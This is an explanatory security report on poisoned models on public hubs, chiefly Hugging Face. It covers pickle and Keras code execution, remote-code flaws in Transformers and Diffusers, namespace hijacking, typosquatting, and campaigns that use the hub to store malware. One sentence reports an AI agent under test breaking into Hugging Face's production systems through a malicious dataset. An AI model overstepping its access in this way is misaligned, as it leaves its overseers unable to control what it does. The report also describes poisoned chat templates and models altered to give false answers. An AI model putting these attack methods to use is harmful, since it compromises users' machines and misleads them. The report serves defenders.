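# Poisoned models on public model hubs: telling a proof of concept from an active attack campaign

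## Model hubs, and the difference between a demonstration and a campaign

A poisoned model is a machine learning model that someone has built or altered to harm whoever uses it, most often by running hostile code on the user's machine. Poisoned models spread mainly through model hubs, public websites where anyone can upload or download trained models. Criminals upload some of them, but many others come from researchers and bug hunters (people who look for security flaws, often for a reward) who want to show that an attack is possible. An analyst who finds a suspicious upload has to decide which kind it is, and may not be able to tell from the file alone, because a researcher and a criminal can use exactly the same code.

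### What a hub holds, and what loading a model does

Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name, is by far the largest hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 hubs in July 2024 and counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face and 41,346 on Spark NLP, the next largest. Hugging Face now reports over two million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. According to its page *The Model Hub*, members use the site to store, find and share checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model.

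Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder whose address combines the publisher's name and the model's name. It mainly holds one or more weight files, which contain the numbers that training produced. It also holds a settings file with the model's structure, the files used to split text into the units a language model reads, a description page and sometimes Python code. According to Hugging Face's *Repositories*, these folders run on Git, a version-control system, so the site keeps a history of changes. Account holders can create a repository, add files and compare versions from the browser.

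A user can load a model with one line of Python:

`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("author/model")`

The library behind that line downloads the files from the hub and keeps a copy on disk. It reads the settings file, builds an empty model of the right shape, then opens the weight file and fills in the numbers. If the format of the weight file allows only numbers, opening it is safe. Pickle, a Python format long used for models, can hold instructions as well as data. Unless the loading software blocks them, the machine runs whatever instructions the uploader included, with the user's permissions. Zhao and colleagues rated pickle and four similar Python formats as open to this kind of abuse, and several TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly open. They knew of no way to inject code through safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them, or through GGUF, a format popular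 for running language models at home.

The line also doesn't specify a version, so the library fetches whatever the publisher has on the main branch that day. Hugging Face lets users request a particular branch, tag or commit hash (an identifier for one exact state of the repository), but few people have a reason to do so when they trust the publisher.

### Strangers and trusted publishers

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from someone else, such as a code library, an update or a model. The term covers two situations. The attacker may publish a malicious model from a new account, which requires no break-in but does require a lure to make people pick that upload out of two million. Or the attacker may take over a publisher people already rely on, so that the next routine download delivers malware to users who made no new choice. In the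 first case, the analyst looks for the people the lure persuaded. In the second, everyone who updated during the attack is a possible victim, including systems that update automatically.

Security firms and journalists use "supply chain" both for malicious uploads by outsiders and for takeovers of trusted software. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes Hugging Face as "systematically compromised" because outsiders uploaded malicious models. Its account of Hugging Face includes no takeover of the site or of a well-known publisher's account. The article also reports actual takeovers of other software, in which attackers hijacked the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes and PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, for 42 minutes.

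Specialists' terms are no narrower. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In the July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), a single entry on AI software covers the compromise of legitimate packages, the publication of malicious packages under look-alike names, and what MITRE calls a rug pull. In a rug pull, an attacker publishes a harmless package, waits for it to gain users and then replaces it with a malicious version.

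Attackers can also take over trusted accounts or their names. Zhao and colleagues described attackers using leaked login tokens to act as reputable accounts, and others registering abandoned names that once belonged to respected organisations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. A program that still downloads a model from the old address could then receive a file uploaded by the new owner.

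### Four kinds of case

Most suspicious uploads belong to one of four kinds. The examples are invented.

A harmless demonstration has a payload (the part of the file that does the attacker's work) that does nothing worse than prove it ran:

A student uploads a model that opens the calculator program when someone loads it. The description page reads "security test, do not use".

With a live payload of unclear purpose, the code would hurt whoever loaded it, but nothing around it shows what its maker wanted. The usual example is a reverse shell, which makes the victim's machine connect out to the attacker and accept commands:

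A three-day-old account uploads one model with a blank description page. Loading the model opens a reverse shell that tries to connect to a rented server, but the server no longer responds.

Sometimes an attacker uses a hub merely as a file store for malware. The hub offers free storage at an address that company firewalls tend to allow, and the victims may never have heard of it:

A fake invoice starts a hidden script on an accountant's laptop. The script downloads a password-stealing program from a hub repository that contains no model.

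In an active campaign against people who want models, the upload itself is the bait, and there is normally more than one:

> In one week, four new accounts publish "faster" copies of a popular image model. Each copy installs the same password stealer, which sends data to the same server.

"Unclear purpose" describes the state of the evidence, so a case can leave that category once someone finds the account's other uploads or a researcher claims the file. A file store usually belongs to some sort of campaign, but it is a separate category because it endangers different people, whom a warning to data scientists would not reach.

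### What the standards mean by "campaign" and "incident"

Security teams exchange threat information in a common format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). OASIS (2025), the standards body responsible for it, defines a campaign as a grouping of hostile behaviours that describes a set of malicious activities or attacks "that occur over a period of time against a specific set of targets". The standard's example is a crime syndicate that targets one bank's executives over one summer, using a particular malware variant and new command servers, to learn about a merger. The definition therefore requires several linked acts, a period of time and identifiable targets, and OASIS adds that campaigns usually have well-defined objectives. A single upload with a reverse shell and no known target does not meet this definition, however harmful the payload.

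The definition does not require any attack to succeed. A wave of poisoned uploads could still be a campaign even if the hub removed them before anyone downloaded them.

The record format requires less than the definition. Apart from the bookkeeping fields in every STIX record, an analyst has to supply only a name. The dates on which the campaign was first and last seen are optional, as are its objective and the separate records that link it to targets, malware and servers. An analyst can therefore share a file labelled "campaign" that contains none of the evidence for one. For doubtful cases, OASIS provides another type of record, the grouping, which ties items together with a stated context such as "suspicious activity" and suits an ongoing investigation. A grouping is arguably the right record for three odd uploads from one account whose owner nobody has identified.

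Each case study in MITRE ATLAS has a type, either "Exercise" or "Incident". This matches the description by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024), which says the case studies are based on real-world attacks or on realistic red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system to test it. In one exercise, a security researcher known as threlfall_hax set up organisation accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real organisations. People from those organisations took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to any models they uploaded, including the ability to replace them with malicious versions.

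The incident label does not establish criminal intent. MITRE applies it to the nullifAI models, two uploads containing reverse shells. ReversingLabs, which found them, thought they looked more like a proof of concept, but *nullifAI*, a catalogue entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), lists a "type of compromise" for them. The ATLAS record gives the actor as unknown, which may be why MITRE used the label, since an exercise needs someone to claim responsibility for it.

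Techniques in ATLAS, as opposed to cases, carry a maturity level. MITRE introduced the levels in September 2025, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the definitions:

| Level | Evidence behind the technique | Example in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting | Tampering with the AI hardware supply chain |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Replacing software images in a victim's container registry |
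| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident | Compromising a model that others download |

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents a filter on these levels as a way for defenders to tell emerging threats from mature ones. The filter is useful for that purpose, but it cannot classify a particular file, because the student's calculator model and the password thieves both use a "Realized" technique.

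### Three questions that people confuse

Reports on poisoned models often cover only one of three questions: whether the file works, whether its maker intended harm, and whether anyone was harmed. They leave the reader to assume the answers to the other two.

An analyst can determine whether a file works by reading the code or running it on an isolated machine. A malicious file can work without taking over the computer. Since July 2026, the MITRE ATLAS entry on unsafe artifacts has included components such as chat templates, the small programs that turn a conversation into the text a language model reads. An attacker can use a template to change the model's answers without exploiting any software flaw.

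Malicious intent is harder to establish, and deception alone does not prove it. In an exercise called PoisonGPT, which MITRE also records, researchers edited the open model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's. A criminal would have chosen much the same disguise, but the researchers disclosed what they had done, and Hugging Face disabled the repository.

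Download counts are a poor guide to whether anyone was harmed, because that depends on what happened on other people's machines. Another group of researchers noticed that ChatGPT recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. They uploaded an empty package under that name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads, none of which could have harmed anyone. By contrast, threlfall_hax did not intend to steal anything with the organisation accounts, but real employees gave an outsider control over their models, and their employers might reasonably call that a harm.

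| Kind of case | Does the file work? | Was harm intended? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless demonstration | Usually, with a trivial effect | No | No, barring accidents |
| Live payload of unclear purpose | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hub as a file store | As malware, though seldom as a model | Yes, towards people reached by another route | Possibly, but the hub's own records will not show it |
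| Active campaign against people who want models | Usually | Yes | Often, though a failed campaign is still one |

### What depends on the answer

Intent and targets determine who needs a warning. For a demonstration, it is enough to notify the hub and perhaps the uploader. A campaign requires warning everyone who downloaded any of the linked models and sharing the server addresses and file fingerprints with other defenders. If the attackers used the hub only to store files, the warning should go to the targets of the e-mail or website that started the infection.

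How to treat a machine depends mostly on whether the payload works and whether it ran there. A computer that loaded the student's calculator model needs little more than the file deleted. One that opened a reverse shell needs to be isolated, and its owner should replace the passwords and keys stored on it. This holds even if the analyst suspects that a bug hunter uploaded the model, because somebody still had control of the machine.

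Estimates of the threat's size vary widely with what people count. The Next Web reports that the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or a little over one model in a hundred. Zhao and colleagues ran their own detector over some 705,000 models on a copy of Hugging Face and identified 91 as malicious, roughly one in 7,700. The studies used different tools at different times, so the gap does not show a trend. Most of it probably comes from the difference between "suspicious" and "malicious". Even the 91 could include demonstrations, since the detector classified code by its behaviour and could not determine why someone had uploaded it.

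Neither figure is a count of campaigns. Counting campaigns requires linking uploads to each other, as the firm Koi Security did on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for AI agents. According to The Next Web, Koi found 341 malicious entries among 2,857 and traced 335 of them to a single operation.

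## How attackers get poisoned models to users

An attacker whom users don't know has to lure them to a poisoned model, while one who can publish under a trusted name already has an audience. Criminals have used every type of lure, but the evidence on publishing under trusted names comes mostly from researchers.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Copied name or description | A free account | Real attacks |
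| Fashionable lure | A free account and good timing | Real attacks |
| Inflated likes and downloads | Many accounts, or a script that repeats downloads | A real attack, on strong suspicion |
| Small test model | A tiny model that works | A real mining campaign |
| Upload changed later | A model that people already use | A real campaign |
| Abandoned account name | A deleted account whose models other software still requests | Demonstrations |
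| Leaked write token | A token that its owner exposed by accident | Researchers found usable tokens |
| Break-in at the hub | A flaw in the hub's own systems | One intrusion, with no known change to public models |

### Attracting people to a new upload

Hugging Face account names are unique, but an attacker can register one that resembles a company's name, or the real name if the company has never joined. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, published in 2024, describes accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. The firm's researchers found them while scanning more than 500,000 models, and several hosted malicious code. A similar account posed as the retailer Alshaya Group and offered an image-recognition model. Loading the file would have sent the attacker the user's environment variables, which are settings passed to programs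 and often include keys for online services.

Another account, facebook-llama, imitated Meta's official account, meta-llama. Its Python files ran only for users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`, which lets code from a repository run on the user's machine. The files sent a request to a public service that records incoming web traffic. Protect AI called this malicious too, though such a request may reveal only that someone loaded the model, and bug hunters use the same kind of service to prove that their code ran.

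Hugging Face puts a badge on the pages of organisations it has verified. Visitors easily overlook a missing badge, and according to Protect AI, a program that downloads a model has no way to check for one.

Attackers can copy a model's description page as well as its name. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a tool OpenAI had released only in late April.

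New releases also make good lures because users are used to getting them from unfamiliar accounts. When a company publishes a popular model, volunteers soon upload smaller or converted versions for home computers, and an attacker who acts quickly can pass off a poisoned model as one of these.

A malicious upload is even harder to spot when it is presented as an "uncensored" model, one altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developer is unlikely to publish such a model, so the user has no official version to compare with the upload. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes all five as uncensored. They were downloaded 2,428 times, but the number of people affected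 may be lower than Düzgün's title suggests, since one person can download a model several times.

Likes and download counts help people choose among millions of models, and an attacker can fake both. A script can fetch the same file thousands of times. Likes require accounts, which an attacker can create or buy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the fake Privacy Filter reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and its discoverers thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Real users can find a repository once it is on the list, so the total doesn't show how many downloads were genuine.

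Some attackers want computing power more than a large number of victims. Developers who run models on servers with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, often load a tiny model first to check that everything works. It downloads in seconds, its answers don't matter, and developers don't expect it to come from a well-known publisher. An attacker who poisons one may reach only a few machines, but each is valuable for mining cryptocurrency. A mining campaign built on Qwen2, a family of open language models, used this method.

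The rug pull, in which an attacker swaps a harmless upload for a malicious one, also works on model hubs because an ordinary download fetches the current version. The attacker behind the account Mir2k used a variation in November 2026. They hid a remote-access program in two model files and only later changed the files' chat templates so that the models would ask users to run it. Anyone who checked the templates before that change would have found nothing wrong.

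### Borrowing a trusted name

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) details Unit 42's finding that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted account. To exploit this, an attacker needs to find a deleted account whose models other people's software still requests.

Whether users notice a problem depends on how the old account ended. If the publisher deleted the account and its model, requests for the model fail until the attacker recreates both, and someone may investigate the outage and remove the reference. If the publisher had already transferred the model to another account, as a company might after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, so users never see an interruption.

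Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they looked for models that Google still listed as verified but whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained control of the container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The method also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the service running the model and initial access to the user's Azure environment. They removed the hostile code after each test and report no victims.

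They also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that requested models from names anyone could register. The references were in places that few people review, such as default settings and example notebooks. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, offered several models with the same weakness, so a user could receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face.

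Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment, which protects Vertex AI customers but not the projects on GitHub. For those projects, the researchers recommend requesting a specific commit. An attacker's altered files would have a different commit hash, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong model. Requesting a branch or tag doesn't give this protection, because the new owner can create one with the same name.

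The security firm Legit Security had described an earlier form of the attack in 2023 under the name AI Jacking. When a developer renamed a project, the old name became free for an attacker to register. The firm's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* warned that attackers could hijack models and datasets with more than 100,000 downloads. According to The Information, a technology news site, the firm used models published under the name "ai-forever" to show that attackers could quickly corrupt hundreds of thousands of apps. Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets. Two years later Unit 42 could still register abandoned names, so the safeguard apparently left many unprotected. Both firms' figures measure how many projects or people an attacker could have reached, not the number of victims.

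An attacker with a leaked write token can upload poisoned files through the real account. A write token is a long password that lets a program upload files, and developers sometimes leave one in published code. In 2023 Lasso Security, another security firm, found working Hugging Face tokens in public code, some with permission to change the models of well-known organisations. Those tokens no longer work, but developers can easily leak others, and a poisoned model can also steal them. The fake Alshaya model, for example, would have stolen any token that a user kept in an environment variable.

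Attackers could also impersonate software that publishers trust. Hugging Face has a bot that converts older model files to safetensors and proposes the result to the repository's owner as a change. In a demonstration, the security firm HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let its researchers pose as this bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a 2024 article from DeepLearning.AI. An attacker posing as the bot could have replaced models by sending proposals to any publisher that trusted it.

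An attacker who breaks into the hub itself doesn't need any publisher's credentials. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested gained access to Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset. According to SC Media, the company found no evidence that anyone had modified public models, datasets or applications.

None of these accounts includes a real attack in which someone replaced a trusted publisher's model. Saraf and Balassiano describe only takeovers they carried out themselves, and Zhao and colleagues base their warnings about stolen tokens and abandoned names on an analysis of what attackers could do. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since a careful attacker would choose a model that few people inspect. Criminals have also done the equivalent with ordinary software, when they hijacked PyTorch Lightning. An analyst who finds hostile code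 in a well-known publisher's repository should therefore take the possibility of a compromised account seriously, while recognising that it would be unusual.

### Using the hub as a file store

In four further sets of attacks, criminals used Hugging Face to store or advertise malware and had no interest in people who wanted models.

Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery*, from January 2026, describes a campaign against Android users. Victims probably first saw an advert or pop-up warning that their phone was infected and offering a free security app called TrustBastion. The app contained nothing obviously dangerous, but it immediately demanded an update, using screens that resembled Google's own. The update, downloaded from a Hugging Face dataset repository, was a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker watch and control a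 device. It could record the screen and show fake login pages for Alipay and WeChat.

When Bitdefender examined the repository, it was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, or about one every seven minutes. The attackers produced a slightly different build roughly every 15 minutes so that security tools looking for the exact fingerprint of a known file would miss the next one. Each build therefore probably involved more than one commit. The repository disappeared at the end of December 2025. Another soon replaced it, with an app called Premium Club that used the same code. Hugging Face removed the datasets after Bitdefender reported them.

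In April 2026, attackers targeted JavaScript programmers through a package on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. Satou (2026) analysed the package in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*. The package contained a plausible logging tool, plus a script that ran during installation and fetched a program from a public Hugging Face repository. The attackers had prepared versions of the program for Windows, Linux and two kinds of Mac, all containing the same malware. The malware recorded keystrokes and clipboard contents, and checked the repository for updates to itself.

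The js-logger-pack attackers also used Hugging Face to receive stolen data. On their command, the malware compressed a victim's files and uploaded them to a private dataset, so the command server didn't have to store most of the stolen data. To a company's network monitors, the upload would probably look like a developer sending data to a familiar AI site.

The account that hosted the malware had published six sports and computer-vision models in February 2026, two months before the malicious repository appeared, which is a more ordinary history than a disposable account would have. The later commits carried the name and e-mail address of an executive at Polymarket, a prediction-market company. Satou concluded with high confidence that the attackers were impersonating this person, since anyone can type any name into a commit. Satou could not establish whether someone had hijacked the account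 or its owner had taken part.

HEAL Security's *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* describes two more campaigns that used the hub as a staging point, both reported by the security firm Acronis in May 2026. The first, ITHKRPAW, targeted Vietnamese financial organisations in January. A malicious Windows shortcut started a chain of scripts that fetched a program from a Hugging Face dataset while showing the victim a picture of a cat. In the other, FAKESECURITY, a script downloaded a second, disguised script from the hub and installed a file made to look like Windows Security.

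The 575 malicious "skills" in that headline are add-ons for AI agents that Acronis found on ClawHub, a separate registry, and they are unrelated to either campaign. Acronis gave no total for Hugging Face. According to SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution*, the firm thinks the true scale is probably larger than what it found and needs more investigation.

The largest numbers come from a wave of fake game cheats that the security firm JFrog reported on 1 December 2026. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) puts the network at 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small applications or web pages hosted on the hub) and 1,559 linked GitHub repositories. At the peak, a new repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours. The GitHub accounts gave one another around 340,000 stars, which are similar to likes,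 or about 200 per repository.

JFrog traced one of these lures, a supposed tool for the game Roblox. The Space sent visitors to GitHub, which sent them to an outside page that looked like an official download site. The page asked them to paste a command into Windows or to open a password-protected archive. The archive contained an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, browser cookies and game accounts. The infostealer looked up its command server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, where the attackers could change it without modifying the malware. They had updated the record 14 times. JFrog did not recover what the pasted command would have installed.

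The 3,501 Spaces belonged to 175 accounts, most of them created in 2025. Some of the accounts appear to have been hijacked, but the attackers used them to publish new adverts, and nobody has reported that they altered the owners' existing models. The accounts also had 201 model repositories. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a security company's weekly report, calls these "compromised", but The Hacker News describes them as containing either more lure pages or nothing. Nobody has published a victim count. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that Hugging Face has disabled the Spaces and that the attackers seemed to expect this. They worked in at least three waves and had new pages ready by the time the old ones disappeared.

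Criminals had already used Spaces in other ways. Unit 42 described the Blitz malware, also hidden in game cheats, which contacted a Space to download further programs and get its instructions. *Reputation Radar* reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Spaces that imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal. Hugging Face's own AI website builder had generated 29 of the pages.

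Most of these operations easily fit OASIS's definition of a campaign, since they are linked hostile acts over a period against identifiable kinds of people. FAKESECURITY is the least certain, because HEAL Security doesn't say whom it targeted. But none of them involves a poisoned model. The files on the hub were Android apps, Windows programs, scripts and web pages. A scanner for dangerous pickles isn't designed to flag these, although ordinary antivirus software might. Loading only safetensors files doesn't protect a data scientist from a fake phone update.

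The distinction also matters for statistics. In late November 2026, JFrog counted 3,501 malicious Spaces, and in the same week Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models in the whole of Hugging Face. A combined count of "malicious uploads" would consist almost entirely of adverts for game cheats.

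## How a downloaded model runs code or misleads its user

Some poisoned model files run code as soon as a library opens them. Others do so only after the user changes a setting or starts a script, and a few run no code but change the model's answers. An analyst who knows the mechanism can tell whether everyone who loaded the model was at risk, or only those who took a further step.

### Files that run code when opened

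Python programmers use pickle to save an object from a program's memory and rebuild it later. Data alone is not enough to rebuild some objects, so a pickle file can also name functions for Python to call. The file is in effect a small program, and the loader works through it from the beginning:

1. The loader reads one instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.
2. Most instructions put a value, such as a number or a piece of text, on a working stack.
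3. Some instructions look up a function by name in the software installed on the machine.
4. Others call that function with values from the stack and keep the result.
5. The last instruction hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

A legitimate model file needs function calls to rebuild its tensors, the grids of numbers that make up a model. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs system commands, because the file format doesn't limit which functions a file may name.

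A pickle loader executes each instruction as it reads it, so a hostile call near the start of the file runs before the loader reaches the weights and before the program can check the finished model. If the rest of the file is damaged or missing, loading fails, but only after the call has run, as happened with the broken pickles in the nullifAI models. An analyst should therefore treat a machine as possibly compromised even if the model "wouldn't load".

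PyTorch, the toolkit that most model developers use, saves a model as an archive containing a pickle file and the raw numbers. For years its loading function passed the pickle to Python's ordinary loader. A setting called `weights_only` replaces that loader with a restricted one, which accepts only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple kinds of data, and raises an error for anything else. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned this setting on by default, which made many programs safer without code changes. Users can still turn it off, and may want to because some harmless older files fail under the restricted loader. The change doesn't protect programs that open pickles without PyTorch.

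The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code even with `weights_only` turned on. Pluto Security, an AI security research company, notes that it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, so people who had turned the protection on before it became the default were still vulnerable.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* (2024), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found that unsafe formats of this kind are widely used on the hub, and they built exploits to show that someone could tamper with such models and share them. Because these formats are so common and nearly all pickles hold ordinary models, a pickle in a repository is not evidence of an attack.

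Keras, another toolkit for building neural networks, has a related weakness. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which applies a function the developer wrote. Some Keras formats store that function in the model file, so loading the model also loads the uploader's code. The code runs when data passes through the layer, and sometimes earlier, while Keras is assembling the model. Keras does not load such functions from its newer file format unless the user turns off a setting called safe mode.

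### The remote-code option

Most models on Hugging Face need no code of their own, because Transformers, the company's library for loading models, already contains the common designs. A developer who invents a new design has to supply Python files that define it, and the settings file points to them. The library shows a message that the repository contains custom code and won't run these files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads and imports the files. Importing a Python file runs it with the user's full permissions, so hostile code runs before the user has given the model any input.

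Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the repositories with such code on five platforms:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
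| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The count includes any repository that carried a custom-code tag or contained a Python file with one of the usual names, plus everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. The totals therefore show where code could run, not how often anyone ran it. On Hugging Face, developers created a few dozen such repositories a month at the end of 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

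Hardly any of this code appears to be hostile. Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and searched those for 7,657 malware signatures. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one signature, but more than four-fifths of the matches came from a signature for a 3D-drawing file format, and most of the others that they list came from signatures for virtual machines. They found no clear evidence of malware. It is therefore quite normal for an unfamiliar repository to require remote code, and an analyst has to read the code to learn anything about its purpose.

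The option works only if users understand it, and many don't. Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online discussions among developers. Some developers thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with the setting that chooses the model's version, and thought setting one made the other unnecessary. The two settings do different jobs, and a cautious user needs both.

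### Flaws that defeated the remote-code safeguard

Users who leave the option off should be safe from code in a repository. In 2026, researchers published several flaws that broke this rule.

Pluto Security found the most serious such flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. When the library read a model's settings file, it copied every field into the program's own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. If the field's value had the form of a Hugging Face address, the library treated it as the location of a kernel, a package of optimised code. It downloaded and imported the package before the user's one-line loading command had finished.

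An attacker could therefore publish a hostile package in one repository and name it in the settings file of a model in another. The model's own repository needed no Python files, and the remote-code option made no difference because this route never checked it. The library already ignored the public version of the field when it read a settings file and removed the internal version when it wrote one, but it did not remove the internal version when it read one.

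According to Pluto, the flaw affected `transformers` versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is probably the accurate one, because Pluto traced the vulnerable code to a change made in August 2025. Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto's first report. Kernels from outside an official Hugging Face organisation now need the same permission as other remote code.

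Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions between August and March, but that figure greatly overstates the number of machines at risk. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, and the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto replies that `kernels` is most common on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable passwords and data. That is a good reason to upgrade, but it doesn't make 232 million a better estimate of the machines at risk.

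Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Pluto wrote that it spent about six months "in the wild", meaning that people were using vulnerable versions, not that attackers were using the flaw. On 26 May 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded "Exploitation: none", which in its scheme means neither a known attack nor a public proof of concept. The entry is now out of date on the proof of concept, because Pluto later gave a public demonstration, which SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reported on 4 June.

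Pluto advises searching saved copies of settings files for the internal field `_attn_implementation_internal` and treating it as a warning sign in any file that came from the hub. The field doesn't show the uploader's motive, because a bug hunter testing the flaw would have needed it too.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a different weakness. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, published on 27 July, explain that the library loaded a model in two stages. The first stage downloaded the repository and checked whether it contained custom code that needed the user's permission. The second read the settings again from the downloaded copy and ran whatever code they led to, without repeating the check. An attacker therefore needed code that the second stage would find and the first would miss. Three CVE numbers cover the ways of doing this:

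- CVE-2026-44827 depended on a file name. When the user had asked for no custom code, the second stage turned Python's word for "nothing" into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check did not look for that file, so a repository that contained it could run code while the model worked normally.
- CVE-2026-45804 was a race. The check used a settings file from one request to the hub, and the other files arrived with a second request. Each request fetched the newest version at that moment, so an attacker could show harmless settings to the check and switch to hostile ones before the second request.
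- CVE-2026-44513 covered cases in which the check looked in the wrong place or never ran. If the user took a model from one repository and its pipeline (the code that connects the model's parts) from another, the check searched only the first. If the user loaded a model from a folder on their own disk, the download stage didn't run at all, and neither did its check.

In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the user did not already have the files. An attacker could not use this race to target a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could briefly switch it to the hostile version from time to time and compromise a small share of the people downloading it. Anyone who inspected the repository while the safe version was up would find nothing wrong. Requesting a specific commit would have protected a user, since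 both requests would then fetch the same version.

Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise people who can't upgrade to inspect a local copy of a model for unexpected Python files before loading it.

No attacks using these flaws are known either. Zaban and Shani describe none. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, reproduces CISA's entry for the race condition, which on 15 July recorded a public proof of concept but no attacks. The database also shows an October forecast that put the chance of anyone exploiting the race condition within 30 days at about 0.4%.

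Zaban and Shani reported another gap in Transformers, which affects users who have already given permission to run a repository's code. Some loading routes fetch the newest version of the code even when the settings came from an earlier one, so the publisher can swap the code in between. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0, where the part that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, overrode the user's choice and allowed a repository to run code.

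Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copied one kind of Python file from a repository to the user's disk before asking for permission, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). The library still asked before running the file, so an attacker's Python file in its cache folder shows that someone tried to load the model, but not that the code ran.

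### Scripts that the user runs by hand

Criminals have had more success putting malicious scripts in model repositories, which requires no software flaw. The fake Privacy Filter repository of May 2026 included a Python script, `loader.py`, and a Windows file, `start.bat`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), `loader.py` fetched an infostealer and ran it on Windows machines. The malware took browser data, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to servers.

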